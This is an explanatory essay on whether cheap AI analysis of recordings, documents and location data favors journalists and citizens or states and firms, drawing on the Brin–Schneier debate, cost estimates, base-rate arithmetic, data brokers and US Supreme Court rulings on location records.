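# Does cheap AI monitoring favor citizens and journalists or states and firms?

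## Watching from above and watching from below

AI monitoring is the use of machine-learning systems to search records of what people do for information someone wants. Police forces, employers and intelligence services do it, and so do newspapers, defense lawyers and campaign groups. Until recently, people had to review recordings and files themselves, so most were never examined. Software can now do much of that work at a small fraction of the cost, and almost anyone can buy it. It is unclear whether this does more to help citizens, journalists and auditors monitor the powerful or to help states and firms monitor everyone else.

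A detective in Oklahoma City and a reporter at The New York Times both had many hours of recordings to get through. The detective, Lauren Cunningham, used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' calls from jail. With Longeye, an AI tool for investigators, she needs less than five, according to a Washington Post article (2026) that The Indiana Lawyer reprinted as *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*. The reporter wanted to review leaked Zoom recordings of weekly meetings of the Election Integrity Network, a US activist group, before the 2024 election. Digiday's *Inside The New York Times' AI newsroom strategy* gives their length as 500 hours, but the figure is "over 400" in the Times's own note, quoted in Ars Technica's *How The New York Times is using generative AI as a reporting tool*. The Times used AI tools to turn the recordings into 5 million words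 of text and find the passages that mattered to the reporter.

Both used AI to search hours of other people's talk, but they differed in how they got the material and what they could do with the results. Officials already held the jail calls, whereas the reporter depended on a leak. The Times could publish an article, but when one of Cunningham's colleagues used Longeye to translate ten calls by a suspect in a child rape case and found a confession, a case headed for trial became a likely plea agreement.

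### What the software does

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that developers train on vast amounts of text, and often images, to predict what comes next in a text. Further training gets it to follow instructions about material it was not trained on. The user gives the model a document and a request in ordinary words (translate this, list the people in it, say whether this complaint alleges sexual misconduct), and the model generates an answer.

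AI monitoring is useful because it can repeat a task thousands of times. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes Cheatsheet, an in-house program that looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter loads a set of police records or public statements and picks a "recipe", a tested workflow for a task such as extracting quotes or classifying items. The program runs many AI queries in parallel and puts the results in a new column. One recipe can use another's output, for example to translate a column of text from social media posts about protests in Turkey. Police tools work similarly. They transcribe audio, label images and put everything into one searchable workspace, according to Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026).

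LLMs can also find things that a keyword search would miss. Zach Seward, who runs the Times's AI team, told Digiday that the people on the Zoom recordings were not dumb enough to announce that they meant to spread misinformation. Finding such intent required searching for meaning rather than particular words. But LLMs produce likely text, which can be wrong. They may attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or invent a quotation, and these errors read as fluently as a correct answer.

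Facial recognition does the narrower job of matching a face against a stored gallery. The software locates a face in a picture and converts it into a long list of numbers, which is similar for two pictures of the same person. It then compares that list with those in the gallery and reports any match closer than a threshold set by the operator. Loosening the threshold misses fewer of the people sought but produces more false positives, in which innocent people are flagged as someone else. A larger gallery also contains more lookalikes. The names come entirely from the gallery, so the software can identify only people who are in it. In New Orleans, the gallery was a list of wanted people. Police there quietly received live alerts from a private camera network for about two years and used the technology in dozens of arrests from 2023 on, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

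### Surveillance, sousveillance and two kinds of tower

*Surveillance* combines the French words for "above" and "to watch". In *Sousveillance* (2003), Mann, Nolan and Wellman use it for organizations observing people, and offer "sousveillance", from *sous* ("below"), for people observing those in authority. Their best-known example is George Holliday's videotape of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King in 1991. The tape led to the officers' trial. A state jury convicted none of them, but a federal jury convicted two in 1993.

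Mann and his students also tried sousveillance out in 2001, walking through the streets and shops of a large Canadian city wearing cameras and projectors that showed people their own pictures. Passers-by mostly enjoyed it. Shop staff objected, especially in places with the most cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewelry stores. Their objections faded when the wearer claimed they couldn't switch the camera off, or complained into a headset to an imaginary boss. These were street performances without controls, so they are weak evidence about people in general. Still, the staff seem to have minded the challenge to their authority more than the photography.

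Two other terms come up constantly in this literature. The *panopticon* is a design by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who set it out in letters of 1787, for a building in which an inspector in a central tower can see into every cell. Bentham, in *Panopticon*, recommended it for factories, hospitals and schools as well as prisons. Foucault, the French philosopher who made it famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), stressed that the inmate always sees the tower and never knows whether anyone is looking, and so behaves as if someone were. (Holding back from lawful acts for that reason is what lawyers call a chilling effect.)

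The *synopticon* is the reverse arrangement, in which the many watch the few. Mathiesen (1997) introduced the word in *The Viewer Society* because Foucault had left out the mass media, above all television. In his account, the audience admires the few it watches, and this does more to make citizens obedient than any watchtower, so a large audience does not act as a check on power.

One inspector cannot watch hundreds of cells at once, so Bentham's design relies on prisoners policing themselves because they can't tell when they are being watched. Cheap analysis removes the need for that uncertainty. The Indiana Lawyer reports that Oklahoma's prison staff monitor nearly 50 million minutes of inmates' phone calls a year, or about 95 years of continuous talk. They are now testing Longeye on those calls.

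### Above and below are roles

The same person or institution can watch from above or from below, so watchers don't fall into two fixed groups. A court monitor is an outside expert whom a judge appoints to check that a police department carries out reforms. The monitor stands above the police but acts for the people they police. Defense lawyers work inside the justice system but look at the state's evidence from the defendant's side. They are also customers for these tools. Longeye offers public defenders a discount, and Axios mentions that JusticeText sells software that helps them get through body-camera footage.

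Monitoring by the state sometimes helps citizens. In Oklahoma, analysis of a contraband cellphone revealed a planned assault on someone in custody, and officers prevented it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, have a five-year, $375,000 contract for a tool named Closure. They use it to restart cold cases and missing-person investigations involving Alaska Natives, some of which rely on scans of decades-old paper documents.

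Journalists don't only watch the powerful. The Times used AI to search hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts for the writing habits of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, and arrived at a single suspect, according to the paper's Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. A large institution was unmasking someone who holds no office and had tried to stay hidden, though this can be defended as in the public interest. Private jets are a harder case. Hobbyists used public records to track the planes of Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, the celebrities protested, and in April 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration changed its rules to keep such flight information from the public, according to Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025). Musk and Swift had a legitimate privacy complaint,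 but they also got a remedy that few people could expect.

### Brin against Schneier

The debate over whether citizens can effectively watch those who watch them is older than AI monitoring software. David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction author, made the hopeful case in *The Transparent Society* (1998). In its opening chapter, "The Challenge of an Open Society," he imagines two cities with cameras on every lamppost and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters, and an officer arrests a teenage shoplifter with great care because strangers may be watching.

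In the argument behind the parable, Brin predicts that cameras and databases will spread whatever the law says; Britain already had over 300,000 cameras when he wrote. He expects the rich, the police and the technically skilled to keep forbidden tools in secret, so a ban would take them away only from ordinary people. He also argues that leaders hate criticism but blunder badly without it, so freedom depends on being able to hold them to account, and people can enjoy privacy once they are free. If all this is right, citizens should try to win access to the cameras rather than stop them.

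The claim about bans seems to be the weak part of the argument. It fits a hidden microphone better than a citywide system, which needs contracts, maintenance and arrests that stand up in court. But New Orleans ran such a system for two years without much public notice.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, attacked a different part of the argument in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). He observes that disclosing something gives the other party power over the discloser, and that mutual disclosure preserves the balance of power only if the two parties were equal to begin with. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search databases, open a record or put the driver on a watch list, while the driver who learns the officer's name can do nothing comparable.

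Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. Taken literally, that would be *V = Iᵖ*, where *I* is the information a party holds, *p* is its power and *V* is what the information is worth to it. Suppose a citizen has *p* = 1, a police force has *p* = 2, and each holds 10 units of information. The information is worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the police. If both then hold twice as much, the values become 20 and 400, and the police advantage grows from tenfold to twentyfold. Schneier meant this as an image and gives no way of measuring *p*. But if the image is even roughly right, an equal fall in the cost of analysis widens the gap between states and citizens, despite equal access to the software.

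He argues that forcing openness on government narrows the gap and is generally good, while forcing it on ordinary people widens the gap. His example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath having questioned him, but Crespo had secretly recorded the session on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

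Brin answered within days, and the Sunlight Foundation's *A Debate* (2008) noted the exchange on Wired's website. In *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin accepts that information is worth more to people with more power, but says the same is true of secrets, so a secretive society favors the strong even more. He says free societies have dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another (regulators against tycoons, trial lawyers against corporations) and by letting citizens form campaign groups, which increases their combined power. He also thinks elites would be the ones to decide who is powerful enough to deserve scrutiny, and would write exceptions for themselves.

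That last point is strong, and the flight-tracking rule fits it well. His evidence on the police is weaker. He writes that officers keep arresting people for filming them and that judges throw out the arrests "every time". He offers no count, and people released by a judge have still spent time in custody.

Brin and Schneier agree more than their tone suggests, since both want cameras pointed at the police. They disagree about whether law can keep the state from watching everyone else, and about how much citizens can do with the footage. Neither proposed a test of his view, but their texts imply some. Brin would be right if officials behaved better or were punished because ordinary people could see them, and if agencies quietly evaded privacy laws. Brin (2015) thought this was under way, writing that street cameras were "steadily (if unevenly) making power more equal". A surveillance ban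 that police forces obeyed would count against him, and so would years of damning footage with no consequences. Schneier would be right if citizens and officials came to have the same facts but only officials could use them. He would be wrong if citizens working together could use a recording to get an officer penalized about as reliably as the police use one to get a suspect charged.

Crespo's case does not settle the question, because the success of his recording depended on a lawyer to present it, a court to hear it, and prosecutors willing to charge a detective.

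### The monitoring chain

All monitoring, in either direction, has four steps. The watcher obtains records, analyzes them, verifies the findings, and acts on them. A failure at any step can make the rest useless.

The first step is obtaining the material, and outsiders often get no further. Longeye is largely designed for material that police get through a warrant. The Times could use its tools on roughly 3 million pages about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein only after the Justice Department released them.

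AI has changed analysis more than any other step in monitoring. Longeye's founder, cited in Government Technology, says the company's AI reviewed 537 jail calls in an open homicide case in San Mateo County, California, and flagged a single exchange. Previously, a detective would have had to decide whether listening to that many calls was worth the time.

People still have to verify what AI finds. Seward told WAN-IFRA (2025) that the axiom in the Times newsroom is "you should never trust an LLM", and reporters there go back to the original material before anything reaches a story. When ProPublica used AI to pick out sexual misconduct cases from a large set of documents, two reporters reviewed each result and confirmed it against licensing records. The makers of police tools recommend the same kind of checking. Longeye links each finding to its source, and Closure's chief executive told Axios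 that its software surfaces material for humans to verify. A newspaper that skips this step risks having to publish a correction, but when police skip it, the harm may fall on someone else, who is wrongly jailed.

Schneier's objection is strongest when it comes to acting on what monitoring finds. Police can arrest people and prosecutors can charge them, while journalists who publish and citizens who complain have to hope that a court, a regulator or the voters will act. People who are arrested or charged may not even learn how the state found them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Axios that the public has trouble finding out whether an agency uses AI at all. Cunningham's department requires officers to disclose when generative AI helped write a report, but she told the Post that Longeye would count as "work product" and probably would not have to be disclosed.

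## What AI makes cheaper and what stays scarce

Tracking where people go became cheap long before monitoring what they say. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated in dollars how much the cost of tracking had fallen. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

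Alito didn't say how much cheaper GPS was, so Bankston and Soltani estimated it. They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour, including benefits. To follow a driver covertly, agents need about five cars, so that one is ready whichever way the driver turns. A radio beeper on the suspect's car cuts this to two agents in one vehicle. With a GPS device, agents only have to install and later remove it. Phone companies will also report a customer's location for a fee.

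| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Location from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Over 28 days, the five cars cost $184,800 and the GPS device $240. The FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use at the time of the ruling. Following that many people by car would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed. Bankston and Soltani proposed, as a rule of thumb for courts, that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper. They admit that ten is somewhat arbitrary. Soltani (2014) warned in *The Cost of Surveillance*, a summary of the work, that once the cost approaches zero, only outdated laws will limit what governments do.

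These estimates leave out the cost of reviewing what the police collect. The omission matters little for a car's route, which fits on a map. But reviewing used to be most of the cost of monitoring phone calls, because someone had to spend about an hour listening to each hour of talk.

### The price of an hour of video

Older video-monitoring systems could detect only a narrow set of objects, and developers had to train them on huge numbers of pictures of each one. Stanley's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (2025), describes the vision language models that are replacing them. These combine image recognition with the general knowledge that LLMs pick up from text. Such a model might find a zebra in a video without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes.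 This probably helps individuals and small organizations most, since only a large buyer could justify paying for a custom-trained detector.

Stanley also gave early prices. In December 2024 the technologist Simon Willison calculated that Google's Gemini could analyze all 68,000 photos in his personal library for $1.68. Analyzing video appeared to cost about 10 cents an hour.

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, image or sound, so the current price has to be calculated from token counts. Gemini processes one frame of video per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding*. Google's *Media resolution* lists 70 tokens for each frame and 25 for each second of sound, so an hour of video uses (70 + 25) × 3,600 = 342,000 tokens. A page of a PDF uses 560. The table applies 2026 list prices from Google and from Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*.

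| Model | Price per million input tokens | One hour of video | Pages per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.10 | about 6,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.26 | about 2,400 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $1.37 | about 450 |

The price of 3.8 Flash is due to double in January 2027. *Gemini Developer API pricing* describes Carbon as Google's most capable model for reasoning. Flash-Lite and Carbon cost half as much when customers submit work in batches. Google charges extra for the models' answers and for any reasoning they do first, but a one-page summary of each hour would add only a fraction of a cent on Flash-Lite unless the model does a lot of reasoning.

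The lowest price for watching an hour of video is about what it was in early 2025. Photos may even have become more expensive. In *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*, Willison (2026) calculated a price per photo about 28 times his earlier figure, though he was using another company's model. Prices for top models are falling slowly. Willison (2026), in *136 posts tagged "gpt"*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for its predecessor. Prices fell much more when a machine's fee replaced a person's wage. Compared with an agent at $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani use, Flash-Lite is about 500 times cheaper and Carbon about 36 times cheaper. Both easily pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test, although they designed it for location tracking and left communications to later work.

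The calls that Oklahoma's prison staff monitor, nearly 50 million minutes a year, would come to 75 billion tokens. Flash-Lite could process them for about $22,500. Paying agents to listen to them once would cost about $42 million. The 3 million pages of Epstein files would cost about $500. (Software, storage and staff are extra, and a police department buying a finished product pays whatever its maker charges.)

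At these prices, the model sees one frame per second and can miss anything that happens between frames. Google also offers a mode in which the model chooses which parts of a long video to inspect, and says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* notes that the test with the largest saving also showed the smallest improvement in accuracy. In this mode, Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly answered about 90% of the questions on 1H-VideoQA, a test about long videos, at about 10 cents per question.

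Ten cents an hour also adds up over enough hours of video. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney write in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that China has over 600 million surveillance cameras. Running Flash-Lite on all of them around the clock would cost about $540 billion a year at list price. A government would use its own hardware and first discard the empty footage with cheaper, cruder software. Still, reviewing everything is much closer to feasible for text and phone calls than for video.

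### Mass surveillance and mass spying

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Spying*, has a useful pair of terms for what has changed. He asks the reader to imagine hiring a private detective. A detective told to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. One told to spy on the person bugs the house and reports what was said in it. (This is a narrower sense of "surveillance" than monitoring from above.)

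Mass surveillance arrived with the internet and the smartphone, because phones, credit cards and email providers routinely record people's movements, purchases and contacts. Storage became cheap enough to keep all these records, so an investigator can now trace what someone did in the past or search without a suspect. Schneier's examples include listing every red sedan that used a road in the past month and looking for signs of a secret meeting, such as two phones that approached each other, turned off, and came back on an hour later while moving apart.

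But none of this reveals what anyone said at the meeting. Governments could already tap phones and break into them, but someone had to listen to the recordings. Searching for forbidden words takes less labor, and China's censors do it, but people easily get around it. Schneier concludes that the need for human labor has always limited mass spying, and that AI removes this limit because a model can summarize a conversation or sort millions of them by topic. A government could ask who has discussed a subject this month, or who is planning to attend a protest. It could also map an organization by finding a person who gives similar instructions to several others, then tracing who those people pass the instructions to.

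Schneier was writing about the future, and he gives no example of a government doing this to a whole population. Smaller cases already exist. Longeye's search of jail calls in San Mateo County was spying in his sense, and the Times's search of the Zoom recordings for signs of intent was also spying in its method. Schneier discusses spying only by governments and corporations, but a leak of internal messages lets a newsroom ask the same questions about who knew what and who told whom, for the period the leak covers.

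### An illustrative model

Suppose that reviewing records becomes so cheap that everyone can review everything they hold. A simple model shows who would gain:

*acted-on findings = records held × share reviewed × findings per record × share that survives checking × chance of consequences*

A finding here is anything that looks like what the watcher is searching for. The hit rate is the share of findings that prove correct when checked. All the numbers below are made up for illustration, although measured hit rates exist for New York police footage.

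A newsroom has a leak of 1 million documents and enough staff to read 2% of them. A security service has intercepted 100 million messages and can read 20%. One document in 1,000 looks like a story, because the source leaked the files for a reason. Only one message in 10,000 looks suspicious, because most people the service monitors are doing nothing of interest. On both sides, half of the findings survive checking. A tenth of the newsroom's stories lead to a resignation, a prosecution or a change in the rules, while the service can act on half of its confirmed findings.

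| | Newsroom before | Newsroom after | Service before | Service after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records reviewed | 20,000 | 1 million | 20 million | 100 million |
| Findings | 20 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Findings that survive checking | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Findings with consequences | 1 | 50 | 500 | 2,500 |

The newsroom's findings with consequences increase fiftyfold, from 1 to 50, and the service's increase fivefold, from 500 to 2,500. In this model, the gain from full review is one divided by the share a watcher could review before, so the watchers that could review the smallest share gain the most in proportion. But the service adds 2,000 findings and the newsroom only 49. The service used to have 500 times as many as the newsroom and now has 50 times as many, while the difference between them has grown from 499 to 2,450.

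Whether that counts as a gain for the newsroom depends on the consequences of each finding. One story can end a minister's career, so a newsroom that goes from one such story to fifty has become a much bigger threat to officials. But if every finding by the service means that someone loses a job or goes to prison, the newsroom's better ratio does not help the 2,000 additional people punished.

Schneier's older image of power as an exponent on information is less hopeful. He assumed that both sides' information grows in the same proportion, which would widen the ratio between strong and weak. In this model, the newsroom's information grows faster because a larger share of its material was unread. The model still includes power, as the chance of consequences, and cheap analysis does not equalize it.

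Once both sides review all their records, the cost of analysis no longer affects the comparison. The service still has a fiftyfold lead because it has 100 times as many records and, although each contains a tenth as many findings, it is five times as likely to act on them (100 × 0.1 × 5 = 50). A further fall in AI prices would not change any of these numbers.

Cheap analysis makes the other factors more valuable. If a new law or a braver prosecutor doubled the chance that a story has consequences, the newsroom would now gain fifty more results per leak, where before it would have gained one. Doubling the number of records would have the same effect, so both sides have more reason to fight over access to them, and governments have more reason to buy data from brokers.

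### Rare targets and false flags

The hit rate of one half was optimistic, especially for a service that searches a whole population for a few people. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are planning an attack, and that a test flags 99% of plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be a plotter.

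This is the base-rate problem. When targets are rare, even a small error rate among the many innocent people produces far more false positives than there are targets. A better test that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would still produce about ten false positives for every plotter. For half its flags to be right, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

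Narrowing the pool first works much better. If ordinary detective work reduces the city to 1,000 people who include all 100 plotters, the original test flags 99 plotters and nine innocent people, so 92% of its flags are right. Running a second 99% accurate test on the 10,098 people flagged citywide could also help. It would leave about 98 plotters and 100 innocent people if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But two AI models reading the same sarcastic message may well make the same mistake.

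AI is more reliable for searching a small set of records that someone already has reason to suspect than for searching everyone's. Leaked records are often of this kind, and so are those on a suspect's phone that police search under a warrant. False alarms are the biggest problem in the kind of mass spying Schneier fears. This gives people some protection from a government that wants to catch only the guilty, but little from one that doesn't mind catching innocent people too.

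### Who pays for errors

The table assumes that the newsroom can check 1,000 findings, up from 20. If each check takes a reporter two days, that is 2,000 working days, or about nine reporters for a year. A newsroom with time for only 100 checks would get 50 sound stories and five with consequences. Its gain from AI would be fivefold, the same as the service's.

A newspaper can't easily skip checking an accusation before publishing it. If the accusation is false, the person accused suffers, but the paper may also lose a libel suit and will lose some of its readers' trust.

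A state can often avoid paying to check the people it flags. Suppose that a proper check costs $100 per person. Checking all 10,098 people flagged in the city would cost about $1 million, or $10,200 for each plotter found. An agency that skips the checks and puts everyone flagged on a watch list saves that money, but exposes 9,999 innocent people to missed flights, interrogations and refused permits. The agency can therefore run searches with a hit rate so low that it would ruin a newspaper.

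How carefully a state checks AI's findings probably depends on what it plans to do with them. A mistaken raid wastes officers' time, and a defense lawyer can challenge weak evidence in a prosecution, so the state has reason to check first. Adding a name to a list takes almost no effort and carries little risk for the state. States are therefore likely to use AI most carelessly for minor penalties and unannounced restrictions, which few people have the money or information to contest.

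Many agencies require a human to review what the software flags. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems from different countries to see how such safeguards work, including Flock's license-plate readers in the United States, live facial recognition vans in Britain and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that one of the features enabling abuse was users complying so weakly with the rules that human oversight meant nothing. The problems appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. They relied on public documents and chose the systems partly because they were well documented, so they can't say how common these problems are. Better software may not fix weak oversight. Stanley worries about unreliable models that work just well enough for people to stop double-checking them.

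### Where the model fails

The fiftyfold gain is an upper limit, because reporters don't pick which 2% of a leak to read at random. They start with the executives' email and search for promising names. If the documents they read first contain ten times as many findings per document as average, that 2% already holds 20% of all the findings, and reading the whole leak would give them five times as many. The same is true of the service. If the first 20% it reviews contains three times as many findings per document as average, it already has 60% of them, and reviewing the rest adds only two thirds to its total.

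The model also treats the number of records as fixed. There used to be little reason to make or keep recordings that no one would review. Now that software can search old recordings for whatever becomes interesting later, anyone with the power to record has a reason to record more. Schneier notes that household assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening but do not yet save conversations. States and large firms can expand their collections at will, while a newsroom mostly has to wait for another leak. But the extra records may be mostly dull, which would lower the findings per record and make the base-rate problem worse.

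Citizens and journalists may also have weaker models than states and firms. Price is not much of an obstacle for text, since Carbon could read a leak of a million pages for about $2,240. But 10,000 hours of video would cost $13,700 with Carbon and roughly $1,000 with Flash-Lite, so a small campaign group might have to settle for Flash-Lite, the weaker model, and miss more. A reporter who uploads a leak to an outside company is also trusting it with the source's safety. Google's terms allow it to use material from its free tier, but not from paying customers, to improve its products. Stanley expects more models to run on users' own computers, which would help keep leaks confidential, though a government can probably afford better computers.

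A state may also be able to automate the last step of monitoring, which is imposing consequences. Schneier and Penney imagine systems that enforce every rule the way speed cameras enforce speed limits. Such a system would detect jaywalking, identify the person and fine them immediately. That would raise the chance of consequences close to 100% without hiring more officers. A newspaper has no comparable system and still has to persuade a prosecutor or a few million voters to act.

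The model's most serious failure is that it leaves out how people change their behavior when they know they are being watched. It counts only findings, so it misses plotters who give up and citizens who stay home from a lawful protest. Schneier and Penney consider this chilling effect the most urgent and lasting harm of AI surveillance. They argue that societies came to accept same-sex relationships and marijuana only because some people could experiment while both were still illegal, and that pervasive monitoring would have prevented this. Their essay gives no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure a social movement that never started. But some people who build these systems expect them to change behavior. The essay quotes Larry Ellison, the founder of the technology company Oracle, as saying that "citizens will be on their best behavior because we're constantly recording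 and reporting."

Monitoring by citizens and journalists can also deter people. An official who expects a leak may refuse a bribe, a success that journalists will never be able to count. Or the official may take the bribe but stop putting things in writing, so even journalists who review all the leaked files will find no evidence of it.

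## Who can get the records

States can get records much more easily than outsiders can, and cheap analysis is useless without records to analyze. A police force or intelligence service can compel a company to hand over data, intercept messages, or buy what it wants from a broker. Reporters and campaign groups can't compel anyone to hand over data, so they depend on leaks, public-records requests, documents disclosed in lawsuits, and whatever people post openly.

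States can collect far more records than citizens and journalists can. Press reports since 2013 describe the US National Security Agency (NSA) collecting nearly 5 billion cellphone location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day, and recording every cellphone call in the Bahamas. The public knows this because Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the files. Leaks have also supplied much of what outsiders know about surveillance in China.

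The people under scrutiny often control the other routes to records as well. Police departments usually decide who sees body-camera footage, and an agency that receives a records request can delay it or black out pages. Lawsuits are harder to stall because a judge can order disclosure, but whoever sues needs legal grounds and money for lawyers.

### From a phone app to an analyst's question

Governments call the data they can buy about people, such as phone locations and browsing records, *commercially available information*. *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), by the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), traces how this data reaches US agencies. Both groups campaign for civil liberties and were supporting one side in a lawsuit, so they had reason to stress the dangers, but much of their evidence comes from the agencies' own memos and letters.

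A company called X-Mode paid developers to put its code in ordinary apps, including a weather app and Muslim prayer and dating apps. The apps sent each phone's location to X-Mode, which sold the data to customers that included the US military.

Brokers combine data from apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records into profiles of individuals. Some also sell search tools. With Locate X, a customer can draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it, and see where else one of those phones has been. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X.

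Once an agency has the data, its own rules govern the searches. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps American phone locations in a separate database, and its analysts need only internal approval to search it. Several military agencies have also bought "netflow" records, which can reveal which websites a person visits. One such database grows by more than 100 billion records a day, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, has said that this kind of information would be top secret if the CIA had gathered it by traditional means.

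The location trails often come without names, but it is easy to identify a phone's owner from the house where it is kept at night and the office where it is during the day. Agencies have long used software such as Palantir's Gotham to combine purchased data with other records. These programs mostly match datasets on a shared detail, such as a name or phone number, and build a "pattern of life" showing someone's routines and contacts.

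LLMs make it possible to use material that has no such fields to match, including reports, transcripts and social media posts. They also let an analyst ask the kind of question Schneier feared, such as who is likely to join a protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That example comes from Just Security, which says the Pentagon now has both the data and the software needed to ask such a question but reports no case of it doing so.

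In principle, newspapers can buy records in this market too. But agencies spend millions of dollars on access, and a newspaper that identified an official's phone would still have to justify tracking thousands of other people to find it.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

LLMs can also identify the author of a text from its content and style. Just Security cites studies in which LLM agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a published set of anonymized interviews.

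The most thorough of these experiments is probably *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Lermen and colleagues (2026). One of their tests linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. Across all tests, LLM methods found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that level of accuracy. So that they could check the matches, the researchers chose people who had publicly linked their two accounts, then hid the links. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably reveal less.

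Even at 90% accuracy, a list of 1,000 names would include 100 wrong ones, and a government that refuses visas to its critics might not check the names.

Both sides can use the technique. It could expose an official's secret account as easily as a dissident's, and the Times used a similar idea in its search for Satoshi Nakamoto. But it threatens outsiders more, because much of their material comes from anonymous sources. If an employer can compare the wording of a leaked memo or an anonymous complaint with everything its staff have written, fewer people will dare to leak. A newsroom that publishes a leak in full, with only the names blacked out, may now be revealing its source.

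### Carpenter, Chatrie and the purchase question

American courts restrict the government's power to compel the release of records far more than its power to buy them. The Supreme Court developed the *third-party doctrine* in two 1970s cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers. Under the doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company.

The Court declined to extend this doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained seven days of a suspect's phone locations from his wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court ruled that this was a search, because location records are far more revealing than a list of phone numbers and people don't really choose to share them when modern life requires a phone. It also cited Justice Alito's point in *Jones* that tracking used to be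 costly.

The case left open whether police needed a warrant for records covering a shorter period. The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that they did. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They got a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to provide data on every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users. The police narrowed these to nine and then to three, whose names Google supplied. One was Okello Chatrie. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

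The government argued that two hours of location data reveal little, and that users had chosen to turn on Google's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that two hours are enough to show who attended a political rally. She also noted that Google had repeatedly urged users to turn the feature on, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. In her view, letting police pick any hours they like from a record of everyone's movements gives the government "a virtual panopticon", even if they look at only a few hours.

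The vote was 6 to 3. Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie, since courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant. He also noted that Google can no longer answer such requests. The company moved users' location histories from its own servers to their phones in July 2025, which closed this source of records almost a year before the Court ruled. But many other apps still collect locations, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives Starbucks as an example of a company police might turn to next.

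Neither case decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy the same information, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) notes. Agencies say they don't need one, because buying data doesn't force anyone to hand it over. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the FBI's purchases by saying that "the key words are commercially available", according to *FBI Confirms It Buys Americans' Location Data Without Warrants* (2026). The argument has some force, since it would be odd if an advertiser could look at data that a detective investigating a murder could not.

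But agencies, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. A panel reporting to the Director of National Intelligence recognized this problem in 2022, when it wrote that the state "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices. *Chatrie* also weakens the agencies' position, because users who have not truly shared their location with Google have hardly shared it with a broker they have never heard of. The agencies can answer that users consented by accepting an app's terms, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the Court did not settle what kind of consent would be enough. The reasoning of the two cases seems to favor a warrant requirement, but agencies can keep buying location records until a court imposes one.

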